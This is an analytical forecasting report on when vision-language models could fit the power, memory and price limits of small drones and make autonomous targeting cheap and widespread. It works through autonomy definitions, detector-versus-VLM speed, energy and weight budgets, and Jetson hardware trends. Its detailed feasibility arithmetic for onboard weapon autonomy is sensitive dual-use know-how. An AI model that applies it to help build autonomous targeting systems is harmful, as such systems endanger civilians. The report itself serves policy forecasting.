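# Forecasting when onboard AI makes autonomous targeting cheap and widespread

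## What is being forecast

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Such weapons are older than modern AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts landmines among them. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, sensor readings trigger the use of force without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters by the early 1990s, arguably also meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

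Autonomous weapons already exist, and small drones now carry image-recognition software. A more general kind of model, the vision-language model (VLM), may follow. A VLM takes images and text and answers open-ended questions about the images. The forecast is about when VLMs will fit the power, memory and price limits of a small drone, and when many governments and armed groups will have them. The date matters to diplomats. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they stopped short of a mandate for a treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

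### Who picks the target

With a piloted drone, a person watches the video feed and makes every decision, including whether to strike. With terminal guidance, the person still picks the target, usually by marking it on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes these weapons as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The ICRC likewise holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A weapon becomes autonomous when software chooses the target.

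Policy writers often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. "On the loop" describes a weapon that selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon still counts such a weapon as autonomous.

A group of government experts under the CCW settled on similar wording on 4 September 2026. Their text, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers lethal systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by their human operator.

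These definitions are harder to apply when a person gives the software a written description instead of marking an object on a screen. Under the Pentagon's 2023 text, giving a description mostly does not count as selecting the target. An operator may select a discrete group, such as one particular formation, but not a general class of target or a particular model of vehicle. Under an earlier UN draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a system stays in the category even if a human sets the parameters of the target. This matters a lot for VLMs, because a written instruction is the natural way to direct one.

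A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its owners allow. Just Security describes Anduril drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call. The UN wording is based on capability, so such a drone might count as autonomous under it but as semi-autonomous in daily use. This makes forecasting harder, because a settings change can move a weapon from one category to the other without new hardware, and outsiders may not notice.

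### Detectors and vision-language models

Power-line inspection illustrates what the two kinds of software do. Drones photograph pylons and cables, and the operator wants software to sort the pictures, most of which show nothing of interest.

A narrow detector is a small vision model trained on labelled pictures to recognise a fixed list of object types. It draws a box round each match and adds a label and a confidence score. *From Pixels to Semantics* (Farahani, Hossein Motlagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-line system of this type that reports only vegetation growing too close to the line, with its GPS position. It would not report a kite tangled round an insulator unless kites were on its list.

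A VLM has no such list, and a user can ask it about something new by typing a question. One part of the model turns the picture into numbers, a connecting layer compresses them, and a language model writes the answer one token at a time (a token is a unit of text or image data, often a fragment of a word). In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 prompts for a VLM to answer about images of power lines and damaged concrete. The prompts include questions about which components are present, whether and where one is damaged, and whether visibility is poor.

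VLMs are slower than detectors. Farahani and colleagues ran both kinds of model on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small, low-power computer of the class that drones can carry. On photographs of bridges, the detector took about 0.14 seconds per image. The VLM took about 2.8 seconds, even though it was tiny, with 256 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). An inspection drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel 0.7 metres while the detector processed one image and 14 metres while the VLM did.

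Farahani and colleagues recommend having the detector scan the frames and call on the VLM only when something needs a closer look. The VLM would take 14 minutes to process all 300 frames in ten seconds of video, but about 8 seconds to process three frames picked out by the detector. A VLM therefore probably doesn't have to read every frame to count as "fast enough".

A VLM would be appealing in a weapon for much the same reasons as in inspection. An operator could give instructions in ordinary language, and the software could take the surroundings into account and have some chance with an object that nobody had labelled in advance. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* sketches a speculative next step in which a language model sits above the narrow systems as the drone's "brain" and one person directs a swarm. It does not report a working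 system.

Current software is weakest at judging context. The ICRC points out that many objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them, and that generalised target profiles, such as a shape or heat signature, suit these cases badly. A vision-language model could in principle pick up some of the relevant cues, but it might not do so reliably. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgement either way.

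Flexibility does not imply accuracy. Before Farahani and colleagues trained their VLM further on bridge images, it described one bridge bearing as little more than grey concrete and black metal. After training, its captions mentioned staining, flaking and oxidation. But the comparison covers captions for only three images, so it shows what the output looks like and very little about how often it is right. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a power-line benchmark, counts misses, hallucinations and refusals to answer separately. A claim that a VLM is "accurate enough" needs similar measurements to support it.

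Open-vocabulary detectors fall between VLMs and detectors with a fixed list of categories. They use knowledge of language from VLMs, so a user can type the name of a new category and get boxes around matching objects. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) gives the example of a disaster team looking for overturned vehicles or temporary shelters that were not covered in the detector's training. One such model, YOLO-World, is light enough that *Edge-Optimized Multimodal Learning for UAV Video Understanding via BLIP-2* (2026) includes it in a platform for drone computers. These detectors do not answer open-ended questions, so they are not VLMs in the sense used here. But if they work well enough, they could remove much of the reason to put a VLM on a cheap drone.

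### Why jamming matters

Most drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, call this link a tether. The operator needs it to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones fall or drift off course.

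One answer to jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone, although Carnegie AI Safety notes that the cable can tangle and that shortages have made it expensive. The other is software that finishes the flight when the link drops. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people in Ukraine still flew the drones by hand, with neural networks steering the last part of the flight. Valle also thought full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily.

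Jamming also rules out the easy way to use a VLM, which is to run it on a server. Azimi and colleagues timed the same small model at about 0.72 seconds on a server and 2.76 seconds on the drone-class board, not counting the time to send the image, so an inspection firm with a good connection might well choose the server. But in one weak half-minute of their 4G recording, the connection averaged 2.1 megabits per second and at times dropped to zero, even though nobody was trying to disrupt it. Onboard inference, or running the trained model on the device itself, needs no connection.

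This argument supports onboard computing in general much better than it supports VLMs. Terminal guidance already handles link failures in the final seconds. A VLM would be worth adding only for flights that lose contact much earlier, before a person has seen any target, and even then a narrow detector might be good enough for the buyer.

### Four thresholds

"When will onboard AI make autonomous targeting cheap and widespread?" bundles together events that could fall years apart. They are easier to handle as four thresholds:

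1. A narrow detector selects targets on a cheap module.
2. A VLM runs on a drone at all.
3. A VLM runs fast and accurately enough, at a small share of the drone's price and power.
4. Manufacturers make such systems in large numbers, and many states and non-state groups can get them.

The thresholds are ordered by difficulty, but the evidence may arrive in a different order. Threshold 2 looks close to trivial, since two research groups have already run a complete VLM on a drone-class computer. Threshold 1 takes far less computing, but sources disagree about whether it has been met. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but later in the same analysis they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous after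 Russia deployed it in February 2025. On 5 December 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, described some Russian designs as able to find, select and strike targets without an operator. The disagreement is probably more about what counts as autonomy and how much proof to require than about whether a detector can do the job.

### Putting numbers on "cheap" and "widespread"

President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, as Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). To forecast this, we need a test that two people who disagree about the warning would score the same way at the end of 2027.

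Whether a guidance module counts as "cheap" depends on the threshold. Carnegie AI Safety puts the price of one Ukrainian terminal-guidance module at $150 to $620. If cheap means under $500, most of that range qualifies. If it means at most a tenth of the drone's price, even the $150 version qualifies only on a drone costing $1,500 or more. A power limit set as a share of the drone's average draw also depends on the drone. Farahani and colleagues use a DJI inspection drone with a 349.2 watt-hour battery and 24 minutes of endurance, which implies an average draw of about 870 watts. A tenth of that is 87 watts, far more than a tenth of what a much smaller drone draws.

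The forecast date depends on how many drones count as "widespread." According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. That is about 0.5%, and people still made the engagement decisions. If, purely for illustration, the annual number of AI-enhanced drones doubled every year from there, it would pass 100,000 in 2028 and a million in 2031. Choosing a threshold of a million instead of 100,000 would therefore move the forecast date by three years.

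The following tests are illustrative. Other numbers would be defensible, and what matters most is fixing them before looking at the trend.

| Threshold | Illustrative test |
|---|---|
| 1. Detector selects targets | Two independent investigations document use in war, with no operator confirming the target, on a computer costing under $500 |
| 2. VLM runs on a drone | A drone in flight, with its radio off, answers a typed question about an image it has just taken |
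| 3. VLM is practical | One answer per second; accuracy on a public civilian aerial-image test equal to the best server-run model of December 2026; no more than a tenth of the drone's price and a tenth of its power |
| 4. Widespread | 100,000 units a year worldwide, at least 20 states with such systems, and documented use by at least five non-state groups |

The accuracy test for threshold 3 refers to a fixed month so that the standard doesn't keep rising. If small models were measured against the best server-run model at the time, they might never reach the standard, however useful they became.

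Sources disagree about access under Threshold 4. Carnegie AI Safety argues that a language model on a drone is only as good as the information it receives, and that the United States and China, with their satellites and intelligence services, have far more of it than anyone else. On that view, cheap onboard models could spread widely while the advantage stayed with two countries. CSIS's account of Ukraine suggests that the advantage could spread too, because firms there train small models on small datasets, run them on inexpensive chips and borrow freely from open-source software. But those models handle detection and navigation, so they are weaker evidence about software that has to plan a whole mission. The Ukrainian experience also suggests that production of detector-based systems could pass 100,000 well before production of VLM-based systems does.

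### What the evidence can settle

Budget arithmetic compares what a model needs with what a battery, a memory chip and a price limit allow. It can rule out a given model on a given drone, which helps with thresholds 2 and 3, but it doesn't provide dates. Hardware trends can provide dates through a doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double at its measured growth rate. These dates assume that the growth continues.

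Past benchmark scores show how long small models take to match earlier large ones. Experiments with quantisation (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) show how much accuracy remains after shrinking a model. This evidence is weakest on whether results transfer to aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* warns that categories in aerial datasets often depend on fine visual detail or specialist terms that may not match what vision-language models have learned from ordinary language, so a good score on everyday photographs may overstate performance from the air.

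Laboratory tests measure how many seconds and joules a specific model uses on a specific board. They are the most direct evidence on threshold 3, although they leave out the effects of wind, vibration and heat.

Reports from war are the only direct evidence on threshold 1 and the main evidence on threshold 4. They tend to come from people with something to sell or hide. After a 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

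Published forecasts give dates, but the dates may be for different events. A date for "AI-controlled weapons" might refer to threshold 1 or to command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. It can run on computers far too large for any drone to carry.

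## How much power, memory and money a drone can spare

To run a VLM, a drone's computer must hold the model in memory, read through it fast enough to answer in time, run on the same battery as the rotors, and cost little compared with the drone. Simple formulas can check each of these requirements, but real hardware nearly always does worse than they predict, so they are better for ruling a model out than for predicting how well it will run.

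### Memory

> memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A VLM with 2 billion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each needs 1 GB, or 4 GB at 16 bits. *LazyWeights* (Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali, 2026) gives 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which is more than most embedded modules have. At 4 bits, that model needs 3.5 GB.

A model needs memory for its parameters, its intermediate results, and a running record of the image and text so far. Azimi and colleagues tested a 256-million-parameter VLM whose parameters would take 0.51 GB at 16 bits, and measured peak memory use of 0.85 GB. The operating system uses memory too. On an old 4 GB Jetson Nano, Sanyal and colleagues could keep at most 2.56 GB of parameters in memory, too little for their compressed 7-billion-parameter model, which took 3.2 to 3.6 GB. They ran it anyway by fetching the missing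 part from storage again for every token, so a model that doesn't fit in memory can still run, but more slowly.

The newer Jetson Orin Nano Super has 8 GB of memory, and NVIDIA advertises it for language and vision-language models of up to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest of these takes 4 GB. The rest has to hold everything else the drone runs, which might include a detector and navigation software.

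### Speed

A language model uses all of its parameters to produce each token. The chip can't keep them all close at hand, so it reads them from main memory again every time. This gives a ceiling:

> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a 1 GB model can generate at most 100 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a flagship phone with about 77 GB/s, where an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most 19 tokens per second, however fast the phone's AI processor is. Storing the parameters in half as many bits doubles the limit, which is one reason quantisation matters so much on small devices.

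Sanyal and colleagues' software used 40–64% of the Orin Nano Super's bandwidth, which would mean roughly 40 to 65 tokens per second for the 1 GB model. Faster chips can use a smaller share of their bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that a modest server chip reached 81% of its peak bandwidth while a much faster one reached only 27%, mostly because the processor took so long to launch each small piece of work. Doubling a drone computer's bandwidth might therefore give much less than double the speed. Long conversations slow text generation further, because the chip also has to read the stored context for every token (*From Throughput to Deployment Decisions*, 2026).

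The formula also leaves out the time before the first word. A VLM takes in the image and the question in one pass, and for that stage the limit is usually arithmetic, not memory bandwidth. So:

> reply time = time to read the image and question + tokens written ÷ tokens per second

*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports reading and writing times for a 1-billion-parameter VLM on a Jetson Orin NX, one step up from the Orin Nano. Reading took 1.8 seconds. Writing a full description, averaging 398 tokens, took another 18 seconds, or about 22 tokens per second. At 8 bits the model is about 1 GB, so the board's nominal bandwidth of 102 GB/s sets a ceiling of about 100 tokens per second, and the model reached about a fifth of that. When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, writing took 0.07 seconds and nearly all of the wait was reading.

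A long answer can therefore miss a one-second deadline because of limited memory bandwidth, while a short one can miss it because of the time taken to process the image, which faster memory would do little to reduce.

### Energy and flight time

> energy per query (joules) = average power (watts) × time (seconds)

Zhan and colleagues found that a given model's power draw varied by less than 5% across images and questions, so the energy used for a reply depended mainly on how long it took. The 1-billion-parameter model drew about 14.6 watts and used 291 joules for the long description and 28 joules for the one-word answer.

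Either is tiny next to a flight battery. The battery of Farahani and colleagues' inspection drone holds about 1.26 million joules, enough for more than 4,000 of the long descriptions. The cost becomes noticeable when the computer runs for the whole flight:

> flight time = battery energy ÷ (hover power + computer power)

A drone that hovers at 150 watts on a 50 watt-hour battery stays up for 20 minutes. Adding a computer that draws 9.4 watts, the average implied by Azimi and colleagues' test, cuts that to 18.8 minutes, a loss of about 6%. The percentage depends only on the ratio of the two power draws, not on the battery's size.

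The 150 watts is an assumption, and published figures for civilian quadcopters are often much higher. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) reports that a DJI quadcopter draws 527 watts during a mission, which includes flying as well as hovering. The same computer would shorten that drone's flight time by 1.8%, and it would shorten the flight time of Farahani and colleagues' drone, which averages about 870 watts, by 1.1%. For drones of this size, the electricity a small VLM uses is close to negligible.

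Very small drones have much less energy to spare. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022) lists a 240 milliamp-hour battery for the CrazyFlie, a palm-sized research drone. At the 3.7 volts of a single lithium cell, that is about 0.9 watt-hours, which a 9.4 watt computer would use up in under six minutes even with the rotors off.

### Weight and cooling

The drone also has to lift the computer. In the idealised theory of a hovering rotor, power rises with weight to the power 1.5 if the rotors stay the same. A fuller version of the formula is:

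> flight time = battery energy ÷ (hover power × (1 + module weight ÷ drone weight)^1.5 + computer power)

A 3 kg drone that hovers at 150 watts needs another 7.6 watts to lift a computing module weighing 100 g with its heatsink and mounting (an illustrative figure). That is nearly as much as the 9.4 watts the module draws. Together, the weight and the power draw cut flight time by about 10%, compared with 6% from the power draw alone. On a 500 g drone, the same 100 g raises hover power by 31% and cuts flight time by about a quarter, even with the module switched off.

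These numbers are rough, but a separate calculation gives a similar result. *A Framework for Analyzing Fog-Cloud Computing Cooperation Applied to Information Processing* (2019) estimates that 250 g of computer, including its own battery, adds 23.3 watts to the power a 3 kg rotary-wing drone needs to stay up, compared with 19 watts from the formula above.

A heavier computer can increase the drone's power use far more. For the DJI example, *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* gives a rise from 527 to 687 watts. (The paper gives this as a 20% increase, but it is 30%.) The added mass also slows the drone's acceleration, so the mission takes longer and uses still more energy.

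Cooling adds weight to a drone because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and more watts need a bigger heatsink or a fan. *AutoPilot* (2021) counts the heatsink along with the computer as payload that makes a drone less agile. Without a heatsink, the chip gets hot and lowers its clock speed to protect itself, so the same calculation takes longer, by an amount that is hard to predict. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop on civilian drones, warn that such delays can occur just when the drone has the least margin for staying stable.

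The power test from threshold 3 (a tenth of the drone's power) is therefore a bit too generous as a measure of what the buyer gives up. It counts only the electricity a module uses, so a module could pass and still cut the drone's flight time by a fifth because of its weight.

### Why a slow answer can still be useful

*AutoPilot* estimates how many decisions per second a drone can make good use of. The best rate is about 27 for the DJI Spark, a small consumer quadcopter, and 46 for a nano-drone, which leaves 37 and 22 milliseconds per decision. Azimi and colleagues' VLM took 2.76 seconds to reply, and the Spark would need about 75 decisions in that time. Tuning couldn't plausibly make a VLM of this kind fast enough on the same hardware, so it can't steer the drone.

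Variation in a model's response time is nearly as much of a problem as the average. Butler and colleagues note that a delivery drone flying between buildings has to sense, plan and move its motors within milliseconds, and that even small timing irregularities can destabilise it. Control software therefore needs a guaranteed maximum response time. Zhan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model used from 104 to 428 joules to describe different images at the same resolution, which at constant power means about 7 to 29 seconds. Capping the length of the answer helps, but the model still needs time to process its input.

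Describing a scene allows much more delay. If an inspector wants to know whether an insulator is cracked, the answer is as useful after three seconds as after three milliseconds, because the insulator's condition won't have changed. The drone can hover, or carry on and come back. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the scene changes, so a slow model is better suited to inspecting power lines and bridges than to monitoring traffic.

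This is another reason to pair a slow model with a fast one, as Farahani and colleagues recommend for inspection. The detector and ordinary flight-control software run many times a second, while the VLM's answers affect only decisions that can wait, such as which pylon to photograph next. If an answer is late, the drone keeps flying safely on its existing plan.

Pairing also saves energy. One 26-joule query every 30 seconds averages under 1 watt, although the module also draws some power while idle. But the two models have to share one chip. In Azimi and colleagues' test, the VLM used about 55% of the graphics processor on average while answering, so a badly scheduled query could delay the fast model at a critical moment.

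### Price and classes of device

An AI module's price is best judged as a share of the drone's price. In July 2026 the Orin Nano 8 GB module cost $399, up from $299, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. That is the unit price for orders of a thousand or more, and it excludes the board the module plugs into. The module would equal 40% of the price of a $1,000 drone. For it to be no more than a tenth, the drone would have to cost about $4,000. Choosing less memory saves little, since the 4 GB version costs $349. Even the old Jetson Nano, at $199, would exceed a tenth of the price of any drone under about $2,000.

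The table compares classes of device for running a VLM with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits. The model takes 1 GB, so a device's memory bandwidth in GB/s is also its maximum speed in tokens per second. The module specifications are from NVIDIA and the module prices from Notebookcheck. The phone's bandwidth and power are from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The microcontroller entries, and the hobby board's bandwidth and power, are approximate, typical values.

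| Device class | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 1 MB or less | Not relevant | Under 1 W | A few dollars | Memory |
| Hobby board (Raspberry Pi 5) | 4–16 GB | About 17 GB/s | About 3–12 W | Unstable; some boards have quadrupled since 2024 | Speed |
| Flagship phone | Under 10 GB, shared with apps | About 77 GB/s | 1–10 W | Often $800 or more, sold whole | Heat |
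| Small embedded module (Orin Nano 8 GB) | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $399 | Price, then reading time |
| Large embedded module (AGX Orin 64 GB) | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $2,999 | Price and flight time |

The microcontroller is the device most clearly limited by memory. Its one megabyte holds 2 million parameters at 4 bits, but even the tiny 256-million-parameter VLM would need 128 MB, more than a hundred times as much. A faster chip or better battery would not change that.

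A hobby board such as a Raspberry Pi has plenty of memory, with 4, 8 and 16 GB versions listed in CNX Software's *DDR4 supply/demand stress leads to Raspberry Pi CM4/CM5 price increases* (2025). But it would reach its ceiling of about 17 tokens per second only with perfect use of its memory bandwidth, and it has much less arithmetic power than a Jetson for reading the image. It would suit an inspection drone that can wait a long time for each answer. It used to be the cheap option, but CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports that memory costs have quadrupled the price of some hobby boards since 2024.

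Phones show that the hardware can be light and use little power. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that flagship phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters by 2026. Phones have no fan, so running a model non-stop near the top of the 1–10 watt range would probably force the chip to slow down, but a drone has moving air to help cool it. Much of a phone's price also pays for a screen and other parts that a drone doesn't need, so the computing hardware alone costs less than the table suggests, though it is hard to tell how much less from retail prices.

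Many drones already have adequate memory and power for the small embedded module. Ignoring its weight, the module would cut the flight time of the drone that hovers at 150 watts by 14% when drawing its full 25 watts, and by about 4% at 7 watts. Price is the first obstacle for drones that cost less than about $4,000. For more expensive drones, the next obstacle is time, since the 1.8 seconds of reading that Zhan and colleagues report on a similar board is already too slow for a target of one answer per second.

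The large module can hold much bigger models, but it costs more than many whole drones. At 60 watts, it would also cut the 150-watt drone's flight time by 29%, before counting the module's weight.

The price test may be too strict for drones that already need a capable computer to avoid obstacles and navigate. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* that Wing, a drone-delivery company, is exploring NVIDIA's next small module, the Orin Nano 2, for these tasks. If the module is already on board, adding a VLM costs almost nothing in hardware, and the limits become memory and time on the shared chip. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed the new module's price, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson Orin Nano 2*, and its bandwidth of 120 GB/s is only 18% higher than the current module's. Most of the cheapest drones don't carry a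 computer of this class, so the full $399 still counts for them.

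## Trends in the efficiency and price of small computers

The main obstacle to putting a VLM on a cheap drone is price, followed by slow replies. How soon either problem eases depends partly on how fast small computers improve. NVIDIA's headline performance figures for its small modules have risen more than a hundredfold since 2019. But memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a VLM can generate text, has risen only about fourfold, and prices rose in 2026.

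### Small Jetson modules since 2019

NVIDIA's small Jetson modules are slightly smaller than a credit card. The specifications in the table come from NVIDIA, except the Orin Nano 2's bandwidth, which comes from ServeTheHome. Prices are for orders of a thousand or more units, and the 2026 prices come from Notebookcheck.

| Module | Headline operations per second | Number format | Maximum power | Memory bandwidth | Launch price | July 2026 price |
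|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (2019) | 0.47 trillion | 16-bit | 10 W | 26 GB/s | $129 | $199 |
| Xavier NX 8 GB (2020) | 21 trillion | 8-bit | 15 W | 60 GB/s | $399 | $599 |
| Orin Nano 8 GB (2023) | 40 trillion | 8-bit, sparse | 15 W | 68 GB/s | $299 | $399 |
| The same module in "Super" mode (December 2024) | 67 trillion | 8-bit, sparse | 25 W | 102 GB/s | $299 | $399 |
| Orin Nano 2 (due in the first half of 2027) | 78 trillion | Not stated | Not stated | 120 GB/s | Not announced | – |

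The headline column mixes three ways of counting. A chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, so switching format raises the count even on the same chip. A "sparse" count applies when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, which is rarely true of language models. Without skipping zeros, the Orin Nano Super performs 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 17 trillion in the 16-bit format that NVIDIA used to rate the Jetson Nano.

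The same problem affects data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips run about 13 times as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in the older 32-bit format. At the usual rate of improvement, a gain that large would take more than eight years.

Here are the gains from the Jetson Nano to the Orin Nano Super, five and a half years apart, using maximum power and launch prices:

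| Measure | Total gain | Gain per watt, per year | Gain per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline operations | 142× | 108% | 111% |
| 16-bit operations | 36× | 62% | 65% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4× | 9% | 10% |

Even the 16-bit row overstates progress, because the Jetson Nano used a chip design from 2015. If the comparison starts from the Xavier NX instead, neither 8-bit operations per watt (without the sparse assumption) nor bandwidth per watt had improved by 2024. Both improved per dollar, by somewhat under 20% a year, because the newer module was cheaper. These comparisons are crude because maximum power is a setting, not a measurement, and the Xavier NX's operation count includes specialised circuits that the Orin Nano lacks.

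The arithmetic rows matter most when a model gives one-word answers, and the bandwidth row matters most when it writes long descriptions. The Orin Nano Super can do about 320 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, but a model stored at 4 bits needs only about 4 per byte to write text, so the module can do roughly 80 times as much arithmetic as it can use while writing. manishklach's *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* gives a similar figure of 90 for the H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

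NVIDIA (2026) says the Orin Nano 2 will double the inference performance of the Orin Nano Super, although rated operations per second rise by only 16% and memory bandwidth by 18%. The claim could still be right, because Zhan and colleagues' model used only about a fifth of the bandwidth on a similar board, so better use of the same memory could account for much of the gain. But software that already uses most of the bandwidth can't generate output twice as fast with 18% more of it. NVIDIA also says the new module needs 40% less power for the same performance, an efficiency gain of about 13% a year since the first Orin Nano. Wing already uses the Orin Nano Super in its delivery drones, so at least one fleet could switch to a better module.

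### Phone chips

Apple's more expensive phones show the same pattern. Apple has published the operations per second of its AI processor for most generations, and the memory bandwidth can be calculated from the type of memory in each phone.

| Phone and chip | Headline operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Phone's launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 12 Pro, A14 (2020) | 11 trillion | 34 GB/s | $999 |
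| iPhone 14 Pro, A16 (2022) | 17 trillion | 51 GB/s | $999 |
| iPhone 15 Pro, A17 Pro (2023) | 35 trillion | 51 GB/s | $999 |
| iPhone 17 Pro, A19 Pro (2025) | Not published | 77 GB/s | $1,099 |

Apple's headline figure for operations per second doubled between 2022 and 2023, probably in large part because Apple began to count 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. Memory bandwidth didn't change that year, so the limit on writing speed didn't either. Over the five years, bandwidth grew by about 18% a year, and bandwidth per dollar of phone price grew by 15% a year. Apple doesn't publish the chips' power draw, so there is no comparable figure per watt.

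Phones can generate text at close to their ceiling speed. In *Introducing Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models* (2024), Apple reported that the iPhone 15 Pro generated 30 tokens per second with a model of about 3 billion parameters, stored at an average of 3.7 bits each. The model takes up about 1.4 GB, which puts the ceiling at 37 tokens per second, so the phone reached about 80% of its ceiling.

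These are the manufacturer's own numbers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now independently tests phones running small open models, as well as data-centre hardware. Its measures include speed, delay and power use, so a few generations of results would be a much better basis for a trend than specification sheets.

### Data-centre chips

The longest records are for data-centre chips, whose memory has also improved more slowly than their computing speed. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips that AI developers used between 2010 and 2023 found that operations per second doubled every 2.3 years, operations per dollar every 2.1 years and operations per watt every 3 years. Memory capacity and bandwidth each took about 4 years to double, a growth rate of about 19% a year.

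The rate depends on the choice of chip and number format. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) looked only at leading chips and found that operations per watt doubled every two years. In the announcement of its hardware database, Epoch AI estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, before gains from new number formats, and that cost-effectiveness grew 30% a year. Someone forecasting the price of a drone computer could reasonably pick a rate of 10% or 40% a year, and the choice would move the forecast date by many years. For a VLM that writes long answers, the relevant rates are those for memory.

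Epoch AI has since changed how it compares chips. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. On a server, as on a drone, faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. A large model on a server is also spread over many chips, which constantly exchange results.

Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, applied the index to chip sales. Over that year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So data-centre hardware got about 1.8 times better at running models for each unit of arithmetic. The small Jetson modules got worse by this measure, as their arithmetic grew much faster than their bandwidth.

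The data-centre rate doesn't apply to drones. Links between chips don't help a drone with one chip, and much of the improvement in data centres depends on expensive stacked memory that small modules don't have.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Most forecasts assume that computing gets cheaper. In 2026 small computers became more expensive, and the main cause was probably demand from data centres.

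Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and embedded modules. They also make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM that sits next to AI chips. The two products compete for the same factory capacity, and Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary memory. AI companies want as much HBM as they can get. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, HBM and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

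New memory factories take years to build, so extra demand from AI leaves less memory for other buyers. According to the market-research firm IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND (storage memory) by December 2026 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026).

The memory shortage also affected older hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that prices of DDR4, the previous generation of memory, rose sharply too, because manufacturers had moved on to DDR5. CNX Software reports that NVIDIA decided to discontinue several older Jetson modules, including the Xavier NX, earlier than planned because the memory they use had become scarce and expensive.

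IDC's forecasts for phones show how badly analysts underestimated the shortage:

| Date of IDC forecast | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Up 3–8% | Down 2.9–5.2% |
| February 2026 | Up 14%, to $523 | Down 12.9% |
| August 2026 | Up 27.6%, to $581 | Down 16.7% |
| December 2026 | Up 28.7% | Down 14% |

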